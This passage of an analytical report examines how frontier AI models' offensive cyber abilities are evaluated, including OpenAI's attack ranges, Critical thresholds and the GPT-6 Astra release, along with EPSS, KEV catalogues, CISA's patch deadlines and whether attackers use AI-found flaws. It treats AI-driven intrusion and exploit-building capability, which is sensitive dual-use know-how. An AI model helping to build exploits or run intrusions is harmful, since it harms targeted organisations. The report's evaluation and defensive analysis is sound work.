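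OpenAI has 15 simulated networks of its own, which Epoch AI describes. The model gets an abstract goal, makes a plan, and has to exploit and combine weaknesses of the kind that attackers meet in practice. OpenAI gives the model 16 tries at each network and counts a success if any of them works. This is a generous rule. A model that succeeds on one try in ten would still pass about 81% of the time:

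1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

The rule makes sense for an attacker who can start again without consequences, but less so when a failed try alerts the target, who may then change the passwords or close the route. A score of 80% on OpenAI's ranges would therefore mean something very different from 80% on CyScenarioBench.

### How developers turn results into decisions

AI companies have policies that tie stricter precautions to certain abilities. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, cyber ability can be High or, above that, Critical. The High level covers models that could enable working zero-day exploits or assist stealthy intrusions into companies, according to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can either find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems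 without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyber ability but listed abilities to watch. In its Frontier Safety Framework from the same year, Google DeepMind asked whether a model would help with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Either company may have changed its policy since.

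| Policy | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Working exploits, or help with complete operations |
| OpenAI, Critical, by exploits | Finding unknown flaws and building working exploits for them |
| OpenAI, Critical, by attacks | Complete operations |
| Anthropic, 2025 watch list | Chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware and intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Added harm, whatever skill causes it |

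None of these depends only on finding flaws. A model that found ten thousand vulnerabilities would still not reach OpenAI's Critical level if it could neither exploit them in hardened systems nor run a complete attack.

However, a model can reach that level through exploits even if it can't move through a network or avoid detection. Whether this makes sense depends on the attacker. An experienced group already has people who can do those steps, while someone with little skill needs a model that can carry out the whole attack.

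Under the policy, reaching the Critical level delayed GPT-6 Astra's release and changed its terms but did not prevent it. On 7 August, after a few days of internal testing, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI then paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that the model was Critical, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the added protections, including encryption of the model's files and monitoring of its reasoning and actions. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

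The evidence OpenAI published in September was mostly about exploits. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploit chains for both. This is strong evidence of skill, but the condition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many that is. Irregular, which tested the model together with OpenAI, saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

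Zero Energy provided evidence for complete operations three months later. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's rating, particularly the condition about new end-to-end attacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC cited the same result when it told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Whether a discovery test suits the risk

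Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test for systemic risks. EU law also requires proportionality. A measure must suit its aim and be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and its burdens must not clearly outweigh its benefits. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) applies this principle to tests of AI models.

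They propose that a suitable test should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in ability, specific to the risk in question, and scientifically rigorous. Their example risk is that a malicious person uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source code, and they compare three tests for it. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the section of code that contains an artificial flaw, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to run. CyberGym covers the most flaws and seems to be the most expensive.

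Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three can be suitable for that scenario, but that none covers the full risk of cyber misuse. They seem too generous to CyberGym, which they call highly realistic for complete discovery and exploitation. It only requires models to cause a crash, and its scores no longer separate the best models well.

The answer changes for a different risk, such as an intruder shutting down a hospital's network. A discovery test is much less specific to that risk because the intruder may not need a new flaw. They can get in with a stolen password or a publicly known flaw (an n-day), and most of the work comes afterward. A range suits this risk better, though it would be more realistic if it included defenders.

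This also affects the order of testing. Mougan and colleagues suggest that regulators start with cheap tests and require more demanding ones only if the results suggest a higher risk, since a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. That is reasonable when the cheap test is an easier version of the real task, but finding unknown flaws is not an easier version of breaking into a network. A model that is poor at it might still be good at using stolen passwords and known exploits, so a model that fails a discovery test should still be tested on a range. A cheap screening test for intrusions would be a small, weak network, roughly like The Last Ones. At the prices AISI gives, a full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

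### Attackers' tools and staff

Critics can argue that ranges overstate what a model could do to a real company. The older ranges were small, had no defenders and contained a planted attack route. For Zero Energy, AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version of the model. The flat evasion scores also support this criticism.

The opposite objection is that ranges understate the danger, because they mostly test a model with simple supporting software and no human help. Booz Allen argues for measuring the full system, meaning the model together with its software, tools and freedom to act. In its own experiment, each model attacked a defended company network from one machine, with no supporting software, and only Claude Mythos took full control. Adding an inexpensive piece of software then overturned the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software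 erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen sells cyber security services, so it has an interest in the threat looking large, but the experiment is hardly self-serving because it undermines the company's own ranking.

In November, the NCSC reported that attackers were combining hacking frameworks meant for security testers with cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers can also build on earlier break-ins. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made against the same target.

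Human help matters most when a model gets stuck. A model that stops at step 18 of 32 can't complete the attack alone, but a skilled person could get it past that step and let it continue. For attackers with staff, the average number of steps completed may therefore be a better measure of a model's usefulness than the number of completed attacks. CSIS expects moderately resourced groups to gain most from AI, because they can check and correct its work but previously lacked enough people to work quickly.

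Attackers also choose their targets and can try many of them. If an attempt costs $168 and succeeds against one company in twenty, a break-in costs about $3,400 on average, far less than a criminal might demand in ransom. Attackers may therefore profit by trying thousands of companies, even if their success rate looks reassuringly low to any one company.

Both objections are right, but they apply to different cases. Range results probably overstate the danger when an attacker relying on a model alone targets an organisation with a good security team, and probably understate it when skilled people target a poorly defended one. These errors don't cancel out, and no single correction would fix both.

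Researchers could run the same model on the same network with and without a defending team, and with and without a skilled human operator, to measure how much each affects the outcome. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and RAND also recommends adding active defenders. Results will depend on the defenders chosen, since a team with its own AI tools might react much faster. But an NCSC official warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

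## Predicting and recording which vulnerabilities are attacked

Exploit tests and ranges measure what an attacker could do, but attackers use only a small share of the flaws available to them. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to predict which published flaws they will try next. Catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV catalogues) list the flaws they are known to have used.

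### How EPSS works

An EPSS score is the estimated probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Most of the sensors are honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers) or intrusion detection systems on company networks. Both failed and successful attempts count, according to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3 of the system, which used 1,477 inputs for each flaw. About three quarters of these only recorded whose software the flaw was in. Others recorded whether exploit code was public, whether common hacking tools could test for the flaw, how often people mentioned it on Twitter, the type of programming mistake, the flaw's age, and how raters had answered each CVSS question. The sensor records ran from July 2016 to December 2022 and showed attempts to exploit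 12,243 different flaws.

A machine-learning program builds the model by finding combinations of inputs that tended to go with attacks in 12 months of past data. FIRST tests the method by training a model without the latest two months of data, then checking its predictions against what happened in those months. Version 1 predicted attacks over the first year after a vulnerability was published, but users found this impractical because they plan their patching about a month ahead.

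The daily EPSS scores leave out recent attacks on the flaw itself. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that sensors miss many attacks, so a model that used this information would wrongly give very low scores to flaws whose attackers nobody had noticed. A flaw under heavy attack can therefore have a moderate score. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, scored only 35.5% on 11 December 2021, according to Fluid Attacks' *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*. Its score reached 94.4% six days later and fell to 63.3% the next day. Those scores came from version 1, but FIRST still advises people to ignore EPSS when they have evidence of a real attack.

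The current version of EPSS, the fifth, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks attacked flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security produces the daily scores and sells support for them.

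Most EPSS scores are low. About nine flaws in ten score below 4%. Because the scores are probabilities, it makes sense to add them up, which it doesn't for CVSS scores. If 200 flaws each score 1%, we should expect attempts on about two of them in the next month. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The sum still treats every attacked flaw alike, since EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do.

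### Coverage and efficiency

A security team that can't fix everything needs a rule for what to fix first. The rule's coverage is the share of attacked flaws that it flags. Its efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that turn out to be attacked. A rule that flags everything has perfect coverage but very low efficiency.

FIRST compared two rules on 139,473 flaws with CVSS version 3 scores. Sensors recorded attempts on 3,852 of them in October 2023.

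| | CVSS of 7.0 or higher | EPSS of 10% or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws flagged | 80,024 (57.4%) | 3,735 (2.7%) |
| Attacked flaws among them | 3,166 | 2,435 |
| Coverage | 82.2% | 63.2% |
| Efficiency | 4.0% | 65.2% |

Picking flaws at random would have had an efficiency of 2.8%, so the CVSS rule did only slightly better than chance. The EPSS rule required about a twentieth as much work as the CVSS rule but missed 1,417 attacked flaws, compared with 686.

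Comparing the rules at the same coverage is fairer. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* does this by choosing an EPSS threshold that covers about as many attacked flaws as the CVSS rule, roughly three quarters. The CVSS rule flagged 50.7% of all flaws with an efficiency of 6%, while the EPSS rule flagged 6% with an efficiency of 47%.

Both comparisons use the same kind of sensor records that EPSS was trained on, which probably helps EPSS. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) instead used CISA's KEV catalogue. It ranked 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025 by their EPSS and CVSS scores 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% under each system, or 1,919 flaws. Over the next 180 days, CISA added 40 of these 38,368 flaws to the catalogue. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of those 40, and the top 5% by CVSS included five.

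Among flaws from the first quarter of 2026, EPSS picked three of 11 and CVSS picked four. These numbers are too small to show that EPSS had lost its lead. The CVSS results also depended heavily on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties, because far more flaws scored exactly 9.8 than there were places left on the list. They took the earliest published ones. With other choices, CVSS could have picked from three to nine of the 40 flaws in 2025, and from one to five of the 11 in 2026. EPSS would have picked more than CVSS in 2025 under any tie-breaking rule, but either could have picked more in 2026.

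EPSS had an efficiency of 0.8% in the 2025 test, versus 65.2% in FIRST's comparison. Most of the difference comes from how "attacked" is defined. Sensors record attempts on thousands of flaws a month, while CISA lists very few. An efficiency figure is hard to interpret without knowing which record of attacks it uses.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had ever scored above 50% on EPSS before CISA listed them. But only about 1.2% of all published flaws score that high on a given day. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a high score is much more common among flaws that CISA later lists.

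### Why most severe flaws are never attacked

No severity rule can be very efficient when attackers use so few flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its KEV catalogue for every 100 new CVE records, according to Garrity. At that rate, 1,000 flaws would include 14 attacked ones. About 560 would be rated high or critical, going by the 56% that Lbath and colleagues found for July to October. Even if all 14 were among the 560, the share of high and critical flaws that attackers used would be:

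14 ÷ 560 = 2.5%

If severity were unrelated to which flaws attackers choose, the share would be 1.4%. We would therefore expect attackers to use at most about 250 of 10,000 ordinary flaws rated high or critical.

However, the 1.4% compares new catalogue entries with new CVE records, and many of the entries concern older flaws. Attackers may also start using some of the 2026 flaws years from now. Other records give quite different rates. This table applies the same 56% to each of them:

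| Record of attacks | Share of flaws attacked | Maximum share among high and critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, July 2016 to December 2022 | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Sensors, October 2023 only | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| VulnCheck's catalogue, first half of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| CISA's catalogue, within 210 days of publication | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The last row includes both the 40 flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's test and 92 that the test left out, which CISA had listed by day 30. In each of these records, the great majority of severe flaws have no known attacks.

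### How a flaw enters a KEV catalogue

CISA started its catalogue in November 2021. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers are using it, and clear guidance on how to deal with it. CISA requires the guidance because it uses the catalogue to tell US government agencies what to fix.

VulnCheck's catalogue draws on more than 500 sources and includes everything in CISA's. It lists 4,599 flaws, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). The sensors behind EPSS have recorded attacks on more than 18,000 flaws, according to Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation*, which adds that even this number is too low because a flaw with no recorded attacks may still have been attacked.

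In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 newly catalogued flaws against VulnCheck's decoys, which are real machines with real vulnerabilities. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 in its catalogue. This gives some idea of how much the catalogue leaves out, though some of the other 49 may not matter much to government agencies.

The flaws a catalogue lists also depend on who is looking for them. Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress security, was the first to report 70 of the 495 flaws VulnCheck added in that half-year, more than any other source. Garrity links much of the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack and similar companies, which had begun issuing many more CVE records for WordPress plugins. Part of the rise may therefore come from better record-keeping.

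Attacks that nobody recognises never reach a catalogue. Most of the sensors compare network traffic with signatures (patterns from known attacks), so they are likely to miss a new technique. An intruder who uses a zero-day against only a few targets may leave no public trace.

Evidence that a flaw has been attacked can also emerge years after the flaw is identified. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports that in August 2026, CISA was still adding flaws with identifiers from 2015 and 2019 to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. A low count of attacks on this year's flaws may therefore rise later.

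These gaps can distort comparisons between groups of products. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses catalogues of exploited flaws to compare American firms that had Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that did not. One of its measures is the share of flaws attacked within a month of disclosure. If evidence of attacks on Chinese products usually takes longer than a month to appear, a real fall in those attacks would barely show up in this measure, and the comparison would overstate how much the American firms gained from the model.

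A catalogue entry also doesn't show how widely a flaw was exploited. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all exploited flaws never turned up at more than one in 5,000 organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten. A flaw that attackers used once adds as much to the total as one they used widely, which is a serious problem for using the total to measure catastrophic risk.

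### Estimating attacks that nobody recorded

Researchers at CISA and NIST, the US standards agency, have proposed a metric that estimates the probability that attackers have already exploited a given flaw. Wikipedia's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* dates press coverage of the metric to May 2025.

A flaw's old EPSS scores are an obvious starting point for such an estimate. Suppose a flaw scored 5% at the start of each of 12 successive 30-day periods. If the periods are independent, the probability of at least one attempt during the year is:

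1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A flaw that never looked urgent in any month therefore had an almost even chance of an attempted attack at some point in the year. Adding up such estimates for every flaw would give the expected number of attacked flaws. Comparing that total with the number in a catalogue could indicate how many the catalogue misses.

However, the independence assumption is doubtful. If the 5% mostly reflects uncertainty about whether anyone can exploit the flaw, a year without attacks is much more likely than calculated. Any bias in the EPSS scores would also bias the estimate. An estimate of 46% is not evidence that an attack took place, so a team can use it to decide which machines to inspect but would still need to inspect them.

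### SSVC and CISA's three-day deadline

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does without a score. It is a decision tree in which the answers to a few questions lead directly to an action. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) lists the common questions:

- Exploitation: is there no known exploit, a proof of concept, or an active attack?
- Technical impact: would the attacker gain partial or total control?
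- Exposure: can an attacker reach the system?
- Mission and safety: what would an attack do to people and essential services?

Many versions also account for whether an attacker could automate the attack. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines an attack as automatable if an attacker can reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them.

On 10 June 2026, CISA turned four such questions into an order to US civilian agencies, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). Agencies have until 7 December to start meeting its deadlines. In this table, "listed" means that the flaw is in CISA's KEV catalogue, and "exposed" means that strangers can reach the machine over a public network:

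| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not listed, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

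An agency may have to fix a flaw within three days even if nobody is known to have attacked it, provided that the machine is exposed and an attacker could automate a complete takeover. This partly makes up for the catalogue's gaps. The agency can leave a flaw until the next major upgrade if attackers can't automate it, it isn't in the catalogue and the machine isn't exposed. That applies even to a flaw that gives an attacker total control once a victim clicks a link, which can score 8.8 under CVSS.

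The deadline also depends on the machine that has the flaw. Under the previous directive, every flaw in the KEV catalogue had the same time limit. Now an agency that runs the same program, with the same listed flaw, on a public server and an internal machine may have to fix the server in three days and the internal machine in 14.

Agencies may struggle to answer the questions. The directive says that, for every CVE record, CISA publishes answers to all of them except the one about exposure. On the day the directive came out, Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* put the actual coverage at 45.8%. VulnCheck sells automated answers for 90% of records, so it gains from pointing out the gap, but an agency can't use the table without the answers.

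The security company Tenable raises a different objection. Among the more than 154,000 flaws CISA had assessed, it found that 61% of the actively exploited ones were not automatable, so a team that fixed only automatable flaws would miss most of those in use. CISA's table largely avoids this mistake because every listed flaw has a deadline of 14 days or less. Automation still deserves the extra weight for mass attacks, because an attacker who has to work on each victim by hand can't reach thousands of them in a few days.

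### If AI changes which flaws are worth attacking

EPSS scores depend on how closely a flaw resembles those that attackers used in the past. Past attackers had limited time and skill, and they mostly left difficult flaws alone. If AI reduces the time and skill needed to exploit difficult flaws, attackers may start using flaws that seem unlikely targets based on past attacks.

Suppose a certain kind of flaw takes an expert six weeks to exploit. Attackers have ignored nearly all such flaws, so EPSS gives them scores close to zero. Then an AI model becomes able to build an exploit for one of them for about $1,400, roughly what Mythos Preview's successes cost in ExploitBench. The flaw is now worth using against many more targets, but its vendor, its age and the type of mistake haven't changed, so its EPSS score may stay near zero until someone publishes an exploit or FIRST retrains EPSS on newer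 attacks.

The model can go a long time without being retrained. Martinuz and Ceravolo retrieved scores from spring 2025 to spring 2026, and all of them came from the model that FIRST introduced in March 2025. The scores in use when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview therefore reflected attacks from more than a year earlier.

EPSS may well stay accurate. Version 3 lost only a little accuracy over two years, which suggests that attackers' habits change slowly. The inputs also include public exploit code, so if exploits become easier to write and people publish them, scores should rise. But version 3 was in use from 2023 to 2025, before models could build difficult exploits, so its record is weak evidence about future accuracy. Public exploit code is also becoming a less reliable signal. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 identifiers and found that AI had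 written many of the new ones, including some that didn't work. Empirical Security says version 5 is better at judging such code.

EPSS also covers only flaws with a CVE record. Most of the flaws Anthropic's models have found don't have one yet, so they have no score. Attackers were already using 23% of the flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 on or before the day the CVE record came out, so a forecast could not have helped with those.

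Outsiders can check the published EPSS scores against later attacks. If 10,000 flaws each score 0.2%, sensors should record attempts on about 20 of them in the next 30 days. If the real number were 60 month after month, attackers would be using flaws that earlier attackers had ignored. Outsiders can't inspect the model itself for signs that it is failing. A member of the group that advises on EPSS, writing for CERT/CC, calls its development opaque and notes that the data come from donors who could stop at any time.

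## Whether attackers use the vulnerabilities that AI finds

### Flaws credited to AI

VulnCheck made the most direct comparison between AI-found flaws and real attacks. For the company's July 2026 review, Garrity combined two lists of flaws credited to AI: VulnCheck's record of Anthropic's disclosures and a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. He then looked up each flaw in VulnCheck's KEV catalogue. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%. If we treat the combined list as a random sample, the 95% interval is about 0.8 to 2.2%. The 14 include flaws in Microsoft Windows, Linux and BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Attackers used four of the 14 against VulnCheck's decoy machines.

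Anthropic's findings alone look much the same. Attackers had used one of the 126 with a published CVE record, or 0.8%, but with so few flaws the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4%.

Garrity concludes that attackers are no more likely to use an AI-found flaw than any other, because VulnCheck added about 1.4 flaws to its catalogue for every 100 new CVE records in the same half-year. However, the 1.4 includes attacks on flaws of any age, and most of the AI-found flaws are probably recent. Flaws of a similar age would make a better comparison. About 200 of the CVE records published in that half-year entered the catalogue within 31 days. VulnCheck's 495 new entries, at 1.4 per 100 records, imply about 35,000 new records, so the rate for young flaws was:

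200 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 0.6%

Attackers had more than 31 days to use many of the AI-found flaws, so this benchmark is too low. Still, attackers may well have used AI-found flaws somewhat more often than other flaws of the same age. This could be because AI searches have concentrated on widely used programs, which attackers also prefer. According to Mosk, between January 2024 and March 2026, attackers used 1.8% of the flaws in products of the main Glasswing firms within 90 days of publication, compared with 1.0% for the thousands of smaller or less central suppliers.

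### Firms with and without Mythos Preview

VulnCheck's list contains only flaws that somebody publicly credited to AI, which is a small part of what AI has found. Mosk avoids this limitation by counting all the flaws disclosed in the products of 13 firms (IBM and the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing) before and after they got Mythos Preview, then subtracting the change over the same months at firms without the model. The subtraction should remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups.

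The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, because Anthropic's terms bar them from using its models. Mosk also uses 26 large firms from other countries, but only up to May 2026, since some may have gained access in June.

| Change at the Glasswing firms | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
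| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points, from 1.6% (not significant) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points, from 1.7% (not significant) | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when published | Down 0.8 points, from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% |
| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No significant change |

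People are most likely to quote the fall of about two thirds in the share of vulnerabilities exploited within a month. That fall is statistically significant only in the comparison with the Chinese firms, where its 95% interval runs from less than 0.1 to about 1.8 percentage points. In the comparison with the other large firms, the fall is significant at three months instead. Mosk treats the decline as suggestive, not established.

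Another weakness of the Chinese comparison is that evidence of an attack typically appears 175 days after a flaw in a Chinese product is published, but on the day of publication for a flaw in a Glasswing firm's product. In this part of the study, the catalogues therefore recorded attacks on only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months of publication, compared with 59 in the Glasswing firms' products.

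The share of disclosed flaws that attackers use can fall even if they use as many flaws as before. Suppose that firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, or 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 2,200 flaws and attackers still use 14, the share drops to 0.6%. Mosk thinks this is roughly what happened. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the firms got the model.

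The share of flaws that attackers were already using would fall for a similar reason. Firms often learn of such a flaw because they detect an attack, whereas a model scanning code mostly finds flaws that nobody is using. Adding many unused flaws to the count lowers the zero-day share without preventing any attacks. If the firms were finding flaws before attackers could, the number of zero-days should eventually fall as well, but it had not. These firms had only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably prepared most of them before April, so even a large effect would be hard to see this early.

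#### What the small counts leave open

The unchanged number of exploited flaws is the most important result for judging danger, but it is also one of the least precise. Mosk writes that the counts can rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms, but not a smaller rise or fall.

The comparison with the other large firms covers only two months after the launch, April and May. At 6.5 a month, we would expect 13 exploited flaws, but chance alone could easily produce from 6 to 20. If disclosures rose by two thirds and attackers used the additional flaws half as often as the earlier ones, the number exploited would rise by a third, from 6.5 to about 8.7 a month. Two months of data could not reliably detect that increase, so although the study gives no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws, it does not rule it out.

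The additional flaws looked about as dangerous as the firms' earlier ones. They had about the same scores in EPSS, the daily forecast of attacks. Early scores depend mostly on a flaw's features, so they partly measure how dangerous it looks. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two thirds relative to the other large firms, in line with the rise in disclosures.

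Flaws that looked worth attacking and published code for attacking them both increased, but attacks did not clearly rise. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that offer the best return. If so, a lack of flaws was not what limited attacks. That is reassuring about a model that only finds flaws, but less so about one that also does the attackers' work, because it could add to their capacity.

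### Google's count of attacked flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that the group recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

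That is an increase from 10.6 to 17.6 a month, or about two thirds. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's growth figure as almost 100%, which must be based on a different comparison from these two totals. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If attacks on different flaws are independent, the 95% interval for the growth in the monthly rate is about 30 to 110%.

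VulnCheck's catalogue is consistent with an absolute rise similar to Google's, although its new entries rose by only 10% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. That rise, to 495 entries, is an increase of about 45 in six months, or 7.5 a month, compared with 7 a month in Google's record. Google's percentage rise is larger because it started from a smaller number. VulnCheck records far more attacks than Google does. It includes flaws of any age, and a third of its new entries concern software for managing websites. The additional flaws in the two records may not be the same, and the periods differ slightly.

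Google's figures also show where the increase was. Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Subtracting them from the totals gives:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All others | 8.3 | 8.3 |

All of the growth was in flaws that Google rates as high-risk, using a rating separate from CVSS. Attackers used these flaws about four times as often as before. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst in the Google group, told Greig (2026), in *Google*, that a high-risk flaw lets attackers do notable, direct damage without facing a major obstacle, usually reliably and on a wide scale. An attack on such a flaw matters more than an attack on a minor one, so an unweighted total understates this change.

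Most of the growth seems to have come from n-days. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If the totals include zero-days, they account for about three of the seven additional flaws a month, and n-days account for the other four. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of a program and to turn published examples into working exploits, but their figures do not show which tools the attackers used.

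#### Remote code execution

Google also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws led to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run chosen code on someone else's machine over a network, compared with 26% of the other flaws. This is compatible with VulnCheck's finding that attackers treat AI-found flaws much like any others, because Google measured what an attacker could do with a flaw, while VulnCheck measured whether anyone had been seen exploiting it.

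The difference in Google's risk ratings is smaller than it sounds:

| Google's risk rating | Flaws probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Higher than medium | About 3% | About 3% |

The last row shows what remains of each total. AI-found flaws were twice as likely to be medium risk, but no more likely to be in the group where attacks had grown. Google's researchers also think the overall difference largely reflects how people use AI, because research programmes use it to search infrastructure and sensitive parts of systems. An expert told to search the same code might find equally serious flaws. The sample is also incomplete, because CVE records have no standard label for flaws found by AI, and cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE record.

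Attackers can still use a flaw that AI helped defenders find first, as happened with CVE-2026-1731. An AI research agent from the company Hacktron found this flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. The flaw let someone without a login run commands. Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven days. They stole data and installed malicious programs, including software that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's machine. Customers who had not yet installed the fix were not protected by the defenders' earlier discovery. A count of exploited flaws would include CVE-2026-1731 only once, even though six groups used it.

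### The time from disclosure to attack

If AI helps attackers exploit published flaws, attacks should start sooner after disclosure. The published figures appear to conflict on whether this is happening, mainly because they measure different intervals.

| Record | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue | CVE record published | CISA lists the flaw | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, for flaws listed within 90 days |
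| VulnCheck's catalogue | CVE record published | First evidence of an attack | Median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026, for flaws of any age |
| Mandiant | Patch released | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025 |

Lbath and colleagues, including researchers at NIST, used CISA's catalogue to calculate the time between a vulnerability's CVE record and its listing, and found no noticeable shortening. Between 24 and 30% of each year's entries were listed on or before the day of the CVE record, also with no trend. Lbath and colleagues also cite estimates from Mandiant, Google's incident response company, which seem to show a dramatic acceleration.

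A mean of −7 days does not imply that attackers build an exploit a week before each patch. Take five flaws that attackers first used 60 days before the patch, 10 days before it, on the same day, 5 days after it and 30 days after it:

(−60 − 10 + 0 + 5 + 30) ÷ 5 = −7

The median is zero, and the mean is negative only because of one long-running zero-day attack. Without the flaw used in that attack, the mean would be about +6 days. A negative mean shows that early attacks outweigh late ones, but it doesn't measure how quickly attackers respond to a patch. Both sets of figures can be right, because CISA's medians leave out every flaw listed after more than 90 days and are barely affected by how long a zero-day attack had been running.

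The dates also make it unlikely that AI caused most of the fall in Mandiant's mean. The mean had already dropped from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before systems built on language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

VulnCheck's drop from 120 to 80 days is harder to interpret. The median covers every flaw added to the catalogue in the period, including flaws published years ago. If fewer old flaws are added, the median falls even when attackers reach new flaws no faster. About 200 new flaws were attacked within 31 days in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025. The share attacked on or before the day of the CVE record fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%. Neither figure is evidence that attackers are getting faster in general.

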